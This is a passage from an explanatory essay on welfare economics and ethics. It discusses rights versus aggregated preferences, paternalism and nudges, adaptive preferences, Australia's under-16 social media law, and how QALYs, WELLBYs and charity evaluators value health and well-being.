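Some critics, including Sugden (2008) in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, also object that Sen misdescribed liberty. Sugden cites Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick thought that rights remove some decisions from the group rather than help to rank outcomes. Prude and Lewd each decide for themselves whether to read the book, and the group may then rank whatever is left. This avoids the circle, because nobody has to treat Prude's right as a claim that one outcome is better than another. But the two men may still end up with an outcome that both like less than another. Anyone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one prefers must then admit that respecting their rights has left both worse off.

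Other writers avoid the conflict by counting only tolerant preferences. If the group ignores what each man wants the other to read, it finds only that Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't, so Lewd reads it. Someone who already leaves out external preferences for Dworkin's reasons, or who counts only people's preferences about their own lives, as Parfit suggested, can accept this easily. She can't follow every unanimous preference, but the one she ignores here is mostly about what someone else reads.

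A hedonist faces this problem too. He doesn't believe that an outcome is better just because everyone prefers it, but he does believe that it is better if everyone is happier. Suppose the points in the table show how happy each man would be. Both are happier if Prude reads the book than if Lewd does, and each is happier if he gets his way about his own reading. The ranking is circular again, because Sen's proof works for any rankings, whatever they measure.

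The hedonist can break the circle by adding up the points, because totals can always be ranked. The outcome where Prude reads the book has the highest total, 14, so the hedonist has to call it the best outcome even though Prude would rather not open the book. A group that adds up preferences gets the same answer from the same points. Under either method, nobody has the final say over anything, because if other people care enough, their points will outweigh any one person's.

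Only the hedonist can point out that if Lewd reads in secret, Prude can't be upset by it, so there is no reason to object. This gives people some privacy, but only while they hide what they do. Once Prude finds out, his distress counts against Lewd. In the same volume as Harsanyi, the economist James Mirrlees proposed ignoring some effects of this kind, where a person "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what someone else is reading. That seems reasonable in Prude's case, but the group must then judge which distress people are responsible for, and it can't decide that by measuring how much distress there is.

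### What rights and vetoes add

Harsanyi tried to make room for private choices by counting the utility of being free to choose, V, in the total. Someone who spends an evening reading a novel could usually do more good by helping the poor. If helping the poor would produce 100 units of utility and reading the novel 97, she may read it as long as V is at least 3. This answers the complaint that utilitarians leave people no time of their own. But V is only one part of the total, so the disapproval of enough neighbours could outweigh it.

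A right works differently, because it settles who decides, or what nobody may do to a person, whatever the total is. The man in the arena has a claim against his torturers that doesn't weaken as more spectators arrive. Sen and Williams explain why adding up utility can't produce such a claim. Once a utilitarian has recorded how much utility each person has, he combines the amounts and no longer needs to know whose they were. Sen and Williams compare this to how a study of a country's petrol use treats individual petrol tanks.

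The same point applies when nobody is hostile. Suppose a village holds a hundred votes over several years, everyone has equal stakes each time, and the same ten people always lose. Majority rule picks the outcome with the larger total benefit every time. Anyone who thinks these ten have a complaint believes that the distribution of benefits matters as well as the total.

Vetoes also protect minorities from being outvoted, but only when the majority wants a change. If any ten villagers can block a decision, the non-drivers can keep their bus. If the village has no bus, a veto won't get them one, and ten contented drivers can use it to stop the rest from paying for one. A veto is most useful to people who like things as they are. American slaveholders gained from rules that made slavery hard to abolish, while the people they enslaved needed a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy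 describes a rule that gives everybody a veto. Under that rule, the group can prefer one option to another only if no member has the opposite preference, so most disputed questions end in a tie.

A right to use the public pool protects whoever is outnumbered, without giving them power over everything else the town does. But the town must still decide which rights people have. The twenty claim a right to equal access, and some of the 980 may claim a right to choose whom they swim with. Deciding by how strongly each side feels would bring back the problem that rights are meant to solve. The town needs a view about what people owe each other as equals, and it can hold that view whether it thinks welfare is happiness or getting what one prefers.

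## When may a group override what someone wants?

A town might restrict people because their neighbours dislike them, or to help them. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. A group that counts preferences can sometimes support it, since anyone who counts informed preferences has a reason to take away the glass of acid that a man thinks is beer. It is also possible to count happiness and oppose paternalism, even when people choose what makes them less happy. The best-known argument against paternalism comes from a utilitarian.

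### Mill on liberty

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to stop him harming others. The adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Mill based this on utility, which he considered the final test of all ethical questions, rather than on natural rights. He argued that people do better when others leave them alone, because adults are usually the best judges of what suits them and a majority that interferes in private life often just imposes its own tastes. He also argued that people get better at choosing with practice, and that others can learn from their experiments, including failed ones.

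A hedonist can accept all these reasons. Suppose one of two options would leave a woman 10 points happier than the other. She picks the better one 70 per cent of the time, and an official would pick it for her 75 per cent of the time. Letting the official choose gains her half a point on average. But if she resents being overruled and loses a point of happiness as a result, she is better off choosing for herself.

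The hedonist's case therefore depends on the facts. If the official were right 95 per cent of the time, the woman would gain 2.5 points on average, which more than makes up for the resentment. Mill wanted a firm rule because he thought that when the public interferes in private life, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. This is a good reason for a rule, but a weaker one when the evidence is strong and the loss of freedom is small, as with seat belts. Mill also called individuality one of the elements of well-being. If he meant that choosing their own way of life is good for people however it feels, a hedonist can't use that part of his argument.

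Mill allowed some interference that looks paternalistic. He thought an officer could seize a man who was about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, the officer should warn him and let him decide. Mill also said that his principle did not apply to children.

### Better off by whose judgement?

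The cold-water experiment seems to weaken Mill's claim that people know best what suits them. Kahneman and Sugden described errors people make in forecasting their feelings, and explored whether governments should therefore judge policies by how people feel instead of by what they choose. A council could, for example, find out how much people enjoy living near a park instead of asking how much they would pay for one. The council need not override anybody if it uses these findings to decide how to spend public money, but it becomes paternalistic if it uses them to stop people buying what they want. Evidence that people forecast their own feelings badly does not show that officials forecast them any better.

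In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler way to correct people's mistakes. They recommended arranging choices so that people are more likely to pick a good option, without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level and cake at the back. It has to put something at eye level, so it can't avoid influencing its customers. Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

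Robert Sugden thinks that this test may have no answer. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front. To apply the test, the cafeteria needs to know which she really prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that behavioural economists imagine a rational person with settled preferences inside each of us, whose choices are distorted by psychological error. But even with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, the customer might still want the cake more when she saw it first, without making any mistake. If so, she has no inner preference for the cafeteria to discover. This is a problem for anyone who counts informed preferences, because better information and reasoning may not produce a single ranking.

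Sunstein (2018) replied in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* that the test works in many cases. Often people already know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it, as a satnav helps a driver reach the address she typed in. Other people know that they lack self-control and welcome help. Sunstein conceded that the test does not select one option when people would be content with either outcome, or would come to prefer whichever one the nudge led them to.

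Sugden had also doubted the claim about self-control, in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2017). The customer may say she ought to eat less cake because that is what people say, much as they make New Year's resolutions without taking them very seriously. A smoker who pays for a course to help him stop gives better evidence that he wants to change. Sunstein's reply seems right about people like the smoker, but it doesn't help with the customer. A hedonist can at least say that her case depends on which food would leave her feeling better over time. Someone who counts preferences may have to say that neither arrangement is better for her.

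In *Well-Being Policy*, Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius (2015) propose that officials set aside their own theories of welfare and promote whatever the people they are trying to help see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for those who care about excellence. They mean people's values, not all their preferences, so a smoker's craving need not count against his belief that health is good for him. Under this proposal, a hedonist official should help a composer finish her symphony, even if he thinks she would be happier gardening.

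Haybron and Tiberius base this on respect for persons. The official can follow their proposal and still believe that the composer is mistaken, because they do not claim that her values determine what is good for her. He should choose Y if the hundred people who prefer it do so because of what they value in their own lives, but Z if they value happiness above everything else and have misjudged how Z would feel. This seems a good rule for officials who serve adults with different ideas of a good life. It gives less guidance when someone's values conflict, or when she learned to value little because she never had a chance at more.

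### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster (1982) used the fable in his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have scaled down because their options are poor. If a group counts only what the fox now wants, keeping him away from the grapes does him no harm. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

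People also adjust their wants in ways that seem harmless. Someone may deliberately learn to like what she has, or try living in both the city and the country and find that she prefers the country. One sign of the difference is whether the want changes back when the options change. The fox would probably want the grapes again if the branch were lower, but the woman who tried both places would not change her mind just because she could afford a flat in the city.

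Amartya Sen worried about people who are so used to hardship that they no longer complain. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said their health was ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. None of the widows called her health indifferent, while 45.6 per cent of the widowers did. People were rating their own health, so the figures do not show how ill anyone was. But widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so they were probably not that much healthier than the widowers.

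Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not protest until they learned about other ways of living from a government programme, after which they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain opportunities for everyone, such as the chance to be healthy and well nourished, whether or not people currently ask for them. People may still turn the opportunities down. For example, someone with enough food can fast for religious reasons, a choice that a starving person doesn't have.

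*Adaptive Preference* (Baber 2007) replies that women like these usually don't have distorted preferences. They would rather have clean water, but they put up with dirty water because they see no way of getting anything better. This seems right about many of Nussbaum's examples. In the others, the women changed their minds as soon as they knew more, so a group that counts informed preferences would also have provided the water. It is harder to know what to do about someone who understands the alternatives and still prefers to live with very little. She may have given up hope, or she may have chosen poverty for religious reasons, as a nun does. An official who calls her preference adaptive just because he would want more is relying on his own idea of a good life.

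### Satisfied with less

Adaptation distorts reported satisfaction as well as wants. If the widows had learned to expect poor health, they might also have given their lives a high score in a survey. Richard Layard, an economist who favours happiness as the measure of policy, objected in 2005 that officials who discount people's reported happiness for this reason "play God". Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq answer in *What good is happiness?* (2008) that officials who rely on reported happiness may also go against what people want.

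They compare an average Icelander with an average person in Sierra Leone. The Icelander has a university degree, an income of $36,510 and a life expectancy of 81.5 years. The person in Sierra Leone has no schooling, an income of $806 and a life expectancy of 41.8 years. Suppose both have adapted to their lives and are equally satisfied. An official who goes by satisfaction has to say they are equally well off. But both may strongly prefer the Icelander's life. The official would then be contradicting a judgement they share, and might refuse help that the poorer person wants.

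Satisfaction depends on more than how someone ranks different lives. In Fleurbaey and colleagues' model it is a function σ(f, R, A), where f is the life a person leads, R is how she ranks possible lives and A is her aspirations, the standard she compares her life with. Two people may have the same R but different aspirations. Someone's satisfaction can also fall when her life improves by her own ranking, if her aspirations rise even faster.

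A hedonist can agree that the Icelander's life is better, because the Icelander lives almost twice as long and so has more time to enjoy it. To test hedonism, we need to suppose the two lives are equally long and feel the same throughout. The hedonist then has to say that both people are wrong to prefer the Icelander's life. That is hard to believe, since education and freedom from want are reasonable things to care about. But the example does not prove hedonism is false, because a hedonist already accepts that people can share a preference and still be mistaken.

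We might try to avoid satisfaction scores by ranking one person above another whenever both prefer the first person's life. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that this rule conflicts with respecting each person's preferences about her own life. Suppose Ann cares mostly about health and Bob mostly about income, though both want more of each. They could both live in the city or both live in the mountains, with these invented results:

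| | Health | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Ann in the city | 3 | 9 |
| Bob in the city | 2 | 8 |
| Ann in the mountains | 8 | 2 |
| Bob in the mountains | 9 | 3 |

Ann prefers living in the mountains to living in the city, and Bob prefers the city. In the city, both would rather have Ann's life than Bob's, because she has more of everything. In the mountains, both would rather have Bob's life than Ann's. If we use these preferences to rank how well off they are, the ranking is circular. Ann in the mountains is better off than Ann in the city, who is better off than Bob in the city, who is better off than Bob in the mountains, who is better off than Ann in the mountains.

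Fleurbaey and his colleagues keep each person's own preferences and give up the other rule when people's preferences differ. They suggest choosing a reference level, such as good health, and asking what income, together with good health, each person would find as good as her present life. Suppose two people earn £30,000 and have equally bad backs. By her own ranking, one would be just as well off with £28,000 and a healthy back, and the other with £18,000. The second counts as worse off, because the pain matters more to her. Fleurbaey and his colleagues estimate such trade-offs from a Russian survey of 5,340 people, in which poor health lowered satisfaction less among the young than among older people. But a different reference level can produce a different ranking of the same people, and Fleurbaey and his colleagues admit that they have no complete theory of how to choose one.

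### Margo

In 1991, a medical student called Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries without being able to follow them, painted much the same picture every day and enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Ronald Dworkin discussed her in *Life's Dominion* (1993) and imagined that, before she became ill, she had signed a document asking doctors not to treat her for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

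A hedonist has a simple reason to treat her if she can expect many more pleasant days, but would also count the effects on her family. Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the document. He distinguished people's experiential interests in enjoying themselves from their critical interests in living the kind of life they think is worthwhile. Margo once had a view about how her whole life should go, including how it should end. She can no longer form such a view, so Dworkin thought her earlier decision still held and that ignoring it would make her life as a whole go worse.

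Rebecca Dresser (1995) objected in *Dworkin on Dementia* that many people don't think of their lives as a story that needs the right ending. People also sign these documents without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and Margo can't revise hers now that she is enjoying herself. Dresser thought doctors should give more weight to the patient's current interests.

Agnieszka Jaworska offered another reason to listen to patients like Margo in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that a person can value something without being able to think about her life as a whole. She discussed Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's disease who enjoyed helping with a research project but also thought it was important, and more worthwhile than the games at his day centre. If Margo values her painting in this way, her doctors should respect what she values now, even if she needs help to act on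 it. If she only enjoys it, this argument gives them no reason to set aside the document.

People who count preferences may disagree about Margo too. Parfit's proposal to count preferences about a whole life seems to support following the document. Harsanyi counted only the preferences a person has now, and Margo may have none about antibiotics, though she presumably wants to go on painting. Her reason for signing matters. If she expected dementia to be miserable, she was wrong about her own case, and she might have wanted treatment if she had known this. If she knew that she might be content and still didn't want to end her life that way, better information would not have changed her mind, and doctors have to choose between her considered preference and her happiness. When they don't know why she signed, they have a good reason to treat her, because they can't correct a mistake if she dies.

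### Australia's minimum age for social media

Adults also make decisions for children, whose judgement is still developing. In December 2025, Australia began requiring ten social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The law sets large fines for platforms that don't comply, but no penalties for children or their parents. Most of the people it keeps off the platforms cannot vote.

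The government says the law protects children's health. Its lawyers cited the risks of addictive use, poor sleep, depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts, and worse eating disorders and ADHD symptoms, according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s High Court weighs free speech challenge to social media age law*. Hedonists and their opponents can agree that these are bad for children. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, who first announced plans for such restrictions, gave another reason in CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*. He said companies were seeking profit by deciding what people see. To the extent that the law stops companies from harming children, it is not purely paternalistic, though it still takes away something many children want.

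Noah Jones, who was 15 when the law took effect, asked CBS News why young people should be "blocked from information". His objection was about access to information, not about whether social media makes him happy. Someone who counts only happiness can value that access only as a means to happiness, while someone who counts preferences can give weight to his wanting it, whether or not it makes him happier.

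Most Australian adults support the law. YouGov's *Support for under-16 social media ban soars to 77% among Australians* (2024) reports that support rose from 61 per cent in August to 77 per cent in November, as Parliament prepared to vote. Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids* reports 79 per cent support in a survey of 1,598 adults when the law took effect. Support ranged from 72 per cent among those aged 18 to 24 to 87 per cent among those 65 or older.

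Young people are more divided. The education company Year13 surveyed 1,077 Australians aged 12 to 24 and found that 47 per cent supported the restrictions and 31 per cent opposed them (Tarre, 2026, *Young Australians back under-16 social media curbs*). But more than half of those directly affected were opposed (Dudley-Nicholson, 2026, *More young people like social media ban than oppose it*). In a Western Australian consultation, most of the hundred or so young people who responded did not support the ban in its current form (Commissioner for Children and Young People WA, *What Young People Said*). They chose whether to respond, so they may not be typical.

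The adults' support does not by itself make the law good for children. An adult's wish about what teenagers should do is an external preference, and if a group counted such preferences in the total, 79 per cent of adults could outweigh every teenager in the country. Adults' opinions may still be evidence of what is good for teenagers. The opinions of 18- to 24-year-olds are of particular interest because they grew up with social media, and nearly three-quarters of them support the law. But they lose nothing under it, and few of them know what growing up would have been like if neither they nor their friends had used social media.

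The teenagers' opposition may depend on whether they imagine losing their accounts while everyone else keeps theirs, or everyone leaving together. The difference mattered to the American students, who said they would pay for a joint exit from TikTok. Pollsters who ask only whether people support the law can't tell which situation people have in mind.

The first official results come from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator on 803 children aged 10 to 15. It surveyed them and their parents shortly before the law took effect and again about three months later:

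| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought children without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Had parents who did not know about their recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Expected, then reported, a negative effect on themselves | 43.8% | 19.9% |
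| Expected, then reported, a positive effect on themselves | 19.3% | 11.5% |

Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change. Most children said the law had not affected them. Among those who still had accounts, about half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. A separate study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85 per cent of under-16s still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). The study found "insufficient evidence" of any substantial early effect on use, according to The Straits Times' *Australia teen social media ban has little impact*.

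Most of the children never gave up social media, so we can't conclude that it does them no harm or that they could give it up without missing it. The fall from 43.8 to 19.9 per cent is also poor evidence that children had wrongly forecast their feelings, since the change they were dreading mostly didn't happen. The drop in parents' awareness may be an early harm of the law. Some children may be hiding what they do, which would make it harder for parents to help them, though eSafety notes that publicity before the law took effect may have made parents unusually aware at first.

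The smaller share of children who thought that others were missing out is more encouraging. One child aged 10 to 12 was a little sad about the law but wrote that it "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". If platforms enforce the age limit better, more children may feel this way, or those who rely on social media for friends or information may find they have lost more than they expected. Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026) reports that Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026, so later surveys may show which happens.

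Mill's exemption for children permits a law like this but does not show that it is wise. His reasons for leaving adults alone apply partly to a 15-year-old, who knows more about her friendships than a minister does and needs practice at running her own life. They apply much less to a 10-year-old. A single age limit can't reflect this difference, although it is easier to enforce and makes friends more likely to leave together.

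The High Court heard challenges to the law in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). HeadTopics' *Reddit and Digital Freedom Project Challenge Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban* reports that Reddit argued the loss of political communication is especially serious for people who can't vote. Whatever the court decides about the constitution, a government that restricts people without a vote has to find out what they want in some other way. For *Make the platforms safer*, Osman, Genon and Dezuanni interviewed 86 people aged 12 to 15 because young people's voices were largely missing from the debate. In its three-month survey, eSafety asked children what the right age for an account would be. Their average answer was 13.6, compared with about 15 for parents. In both of its surveys, eSafety asked parents whether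 they supported the law, and about two-thirds did each time. It plans to put that question to children in a later survey.

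## What do governments, health services and charities count?

Many health services, treasuries and charities use surveys rather than votes when they decide how to spend their money. The questions they ask determine whether they are counting preferences or something closer to happiness.

### How to value a year of poor health

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year in full health or anything people consider equally good. NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, uses QALYs to compare treatments. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes the method. Patients fill in a questionnaire about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. Researchers turn the answers into a score on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. The score for each set of answers comes from surveys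 of the general public, most of whom don't have the condition in question.

The researchers ask people how much life they would give up to avoid poor health. If a woman thinks ten years with bad arthritis would be as good as seven years in full health, bad arthritis scores 0.7 for her. For conditions that seem worse than being dead, the researchers describe ten healthy years followed by ten years with the condition, and ask how many healthy years alone would be as good. If someone answers four, the condition scores (4 − 10)/10, or −0.6.

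Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults in this way to produce new scores for the whole United Kingdom (*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026). The worst state the questionnaire can describe now scores −0.567.

A treatment that raises someone's score from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years adds two QALYs. If it costs £60,000, each QALY costs £30,000. In April 2026, NICE raised its standard limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY on the government's instructions, so this treatment would probably pass.

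### Patients and the public

Kahneman (2008), in *QALYs versus Experience*, argued that a healthy person who says how many years of life she would give up to avoid blindness is expressing how much she fears it. He described a study which found that people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, were in almost the same mood as healthy people. He found this nearly impossible to believe, and thought his disbelief illustrated his point.

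But the patients did think that the colostomy made a difference. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, asked colostomy patients how much time they would give up to have normal bowels if they had ten years to live. The median answer was 18 months, which gives a score of 0.85. According to Kahneman, patients whose colostomy had been reversed would give up about twice as much time as current patients, and remembered living with it as hell.

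Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that economists are unlikely to learn much about living with a condition by asking people about their preferences, and should measure the experience itself. Asking patients to trade years of life for full health doesn't solve the problem, because someone who has been ill for decades may find full health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds illness, as Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*.

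Loewenstein and Ubel object that a health service counting only mood would have little reason to prevent paraplegia or kidney failure, since most people with these conditions recover much of their former mood. They think people also care about what they can do, even if losing an ability hardly affects their happiness. They conclude that governments need both kinds of measure, combined differently in different cases.

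The 18 months are good evidence that the patients want more than a good mood, because they know what a colostomy is like. But the figure may be too high. The patients in the study that Kahneman described remembered being much happier before the operation than they probably were, so they may have expected too much from being healthy again.

### Why adaptation cuts both ways

Patients' higher ratings make some treatments look better and others worse. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease* gives scores for the same descriptions of a bowel disease from about 200 patients and 221 members of the public:

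| Crohn's disease with active fistulas | Patients | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Mild | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Suppose a drug costs £60,000 and turns severe disease into mild disease for ten years. It adds 2.1 QALYs by the public's scores, at about £28,600 each, which is within NICE's limit. It adds only 1.1 by the patients' scores, at about £54,500 each, which is far above the limit. Suppose another drug costs £220,000 and keeps someone with severe disease alive for ten more years without improving her health. It costs about £37,300 per QALY by the public's scores, which is above the limit, and about £31,900 by the patients' scores, which is within it.

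So a service that uses patients' ratings instead of the public's will value patients' lives more and the relief of their illness less. A disabled person who wants doctors to try as hard to save her life as anyone else's has a reason to prefer patients' ratings, but if she wants the service to pay for better treatment, the public's ratings may help her more.

Both groups rated written descriptions, so these scores probably understate how much living with a disease changes people's ratings. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical scores to described conditions, but patients gave higher scores when they rated their own health. Mental illness may be an exception, since Brazier and his colleagues cite evidence that people who have had mental health problems give those problems lower scores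 than other people do.

Brazier and his colleagues also argue that a health service should not treat all adaptation alike. A man with bad knees may learn to use a stick and take up a gentler sport, which makes his life better. He may also refuse to admit how ill he is, or stop expecting much from life. These changes raise his rating too, but they are a poor reason to think he needs less help. The same worry applies to adaptive preferences in general.

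Sweden's guidelines prefer patients' ratings, while most countries use the public's, partly because the public pays. That is a good reason to give the public a say in the health budget, but paying doesn't help people understand what an illness is like. A compromise is to inform the public before asking for their ratings. In one experiment that Brazier and his colleagues describe, people listened to recordings of patients explaining how they had adapted to rheumatoid arthritis, and then gave the condition a higher score. A health service that used these scores would be counting something closer to informed preferences.

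NICE still uses the public's ratings to value quality of life. On 27 August 2026 it confirmed that it would replace the old scores, which came from interviews in the early 1990s, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body. The new scores give more weight to anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities.

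NICE tested the new scores on 39 past decisions. The cost per QALY of cancer medicines fell by a median of 12 per cent. For non-cancer medicines that don't extend life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis, it rose by a median of 59 per cent. A rise of that size would take a medicine from £30,000 per QALY to £47,700. Patients' total QALYs rose in every case, with or without the new medicine, so a year of imperfect health generally counts for more than before. Extending a patient's life therefore adds more QALYs than it did, while improving her health often adds fewer. NICE accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out.

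### Money or life satisfaction

Economists usually value benefits outside health by willingness to pay, the most money people would give up to get them. They may ask people directly or, to value quiet for example, compare house prices on quiet and noisy streets. Willingness to pay measures preferences, but it also depends on how much money people have.

The British government also lets officials count WELLBYs. The guidance is in HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, a 2021 supplement to the Green Book, the manual officials use to judge spending. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the recommended value of one WELLBY, in 2019 prices, as £13,000, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. In June 2026 an MP asked whether the guidance would change. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced no new version but said that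 a new edition of the Green Book, published that February, had reaffirmed the importance of well-being.

The bottom of the range comes from the government's value for a QALY. If a year in full health is worth £70,000, and is seven points of life satisfaction better than being dead, each point is worth £10,000. The top comes from research on how income affects life satisfaction. So the monetary value of a WELLBY partly reflects what people would pay for better health, even though the WELLBY comes from survey answers about satisfaction.

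Suppose a council can build a noise barrier beside a rich neighbourhood or a poor one, each with 1,000 residents. Either barrier would cost £200,000 a year. Residents earn £60,000 each in the rich neighbourhood and £15,000 in the poor one. Everyone would be willing to pay 1 per cent of their income for the quiet, which would raise their life satisfaction by 0.02 points.

| | Rich neighbourhood | Poor neighbourhood |
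|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay, each resident | £600 | £150 |
| Total willingness to pay | £600,000 | £150,000 |
| Total WELLBYs | 20 | 20 |
| Value at £13,000 per WELLBY | £260,000 | £260,000 |

Only the rich neighbourhood should get a barrier if officials count willingness to pay, but both should if they count WELLBYs. An economist can bring the two methods' results closer by giving more weight to a poor person's pound. The 2022 edition of the Green Book suggested multiplying each person's benefits by (median income ÷ her income)^1.3. If the median is £30,000, the barrier is worth about £244,000 to the rich neighbourhood and £369,000 to the poor one, so both barriers are justified and the poor neighbourhood's ranks higher. The 1.3 came from research on how much happier extra money makes people at different incomes, so officials who use these weights already rely on happiness surveys.

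Income also matters to the WELLBY calculation. Suppose the poor residents each have to pay £200 for their own barrier. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the 0.02 points of life satisfaction each gains are worth £260, so the project seems to help them. But each would have paid only £150 for the quiet. If £150 is worth 0.02 points to them, paying £200 lowers their satisfaction by about 0.027 points, and the project leaves them less satisfied overall. To avoid this mistake, officials have to work out how much satisfaction the people paying will lose, instead of using one price per WELLBY for everybody.

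A hedonist objects to the WELLBY for a different reason. It measures life satisfaction, which is a judgement and not a feeling. A new father may be tired and irritable on most days and still rate his life higher than before his child was born. He is then better off in WELLBYs even though he feels worse. Britain's official statisticians also ask people how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, and a hedonist would prefer to use those answers.

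New Zealand's Treasury has a standard tool that includes values for both QALYs and WELLBYs. Carnegie UK's *Wellbeing Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026) recommends this approach to governments in the United Kingdom. Officials who use both units must avoid counting a patient's recovery twice, once as better health and again as greater satisfaction. Britain's new Green Book warns against relying on one headline figure, according to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* (2026).

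### Bed nets, cash or therapy

Charities that work abroad have to compare benefits that differ even more. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, needs to know how saving a child's life compares with making a poor family richer. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight asked roughly 1,800 people in poor communities in Kenya and Ghana what they would pay to reduce a risk of death, and whether they would rather have a programme that saved lives in their community or one that gave families cash. Many chose to save lives no matter how many families would have received cash instead.

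GiveWell gave these answers about 30 per cent of the weight when it set its own weights in 2020. It gave its donors' views 60 per cent and its staff's 10 per cent. The result valued preventing the death of a child under five from malaria at about 117 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. Most of that figure therefore reflects donors' preferences about other people's lives, which are external preferences. A group that wanted to follow the recipients' preferences would have to give their answers much more weight.

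The Happier Lives Institute, a British research group, compares charities in WELLBYs instead. It combines the results of many trials to estimate how much a programme improves people's reported well-being and how long the effect lasts. Trials of therapy usually measure symptoms of depression rather than life satisfaction, so the institute assumes that a typical-sized change in symptoms is equivalent to a typical-sized change in life satisfaction, which is about two points on the 0–10 scale.

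At the end of 2024, it estimated that $1,000 produced about 8 WELLBYs when given as cash through the charity GiveDirectly. The same amount produced about 40 when spent on StrongMinds, which runs group therapy for depression in Africa, and 49 when spent on Friendship Bench, which offers counselling in Zimbabwe. On these figures, therapy does five or six times as much good per dollar as cash.

Some of the disagreement with GiveWell is about how well therapy works rather than what to count. In 2023 GiveWell reduced an earlier estimate that StrongMinds was nine times as good as cash to about 2.3 times, because it expected therapy to work less well outside trials and to do less for patients' relatives. In a trial in rural Kenya (Haushofer, Mudida and Shapiro, 2020), cash had raised both people's consumption and their psychological well-being a year later, while a five-week course of therapy had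 no measurable effect on either. But the trial offered therapy to people whether or not they were depressed, so it is weaker evidence about programmes for depression such as StrongMinds.

Comparing therapy with saving lives is harder, because nobody can ask a dead child how satisfied she is. Someone has to choose a neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which living is no better for a person than being dead. A life saved is then worth the number of extra years multiplied by the difference between the person's satisfaction and the neutral point. Suppose bed nets save a child's life for $5,000, and she lives another 60 years with an average satisfaction of 5:

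| Neutral point | WELLBYs per life saved | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 60 |
| 1 | 240 | 48 |
| 2 | 180 | 36 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 |

With StrongMinds at 40, bed nets are better only if the neutral point is below about 1.7. In *The elephant in the bednet* (2022), the institute's Plant, McGuire and Dupret also considered different views of how bad it is for a young child to die. Their results ranged from bed nets being 1.3 times as good as StrongMinds to StrongMinds being 12 times as good.

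A life satisfaction survey can't show where the neutral point is, because a person who answers 2 has not said whether she is glad to be alive. GiveWell avoids the question by asking people directly how they would trade lives against money. But someone asked to weigh a child's life against cash may refuse, and a refusal is hard to turn into a number.

### Does a satisfaction score show what people prefer?

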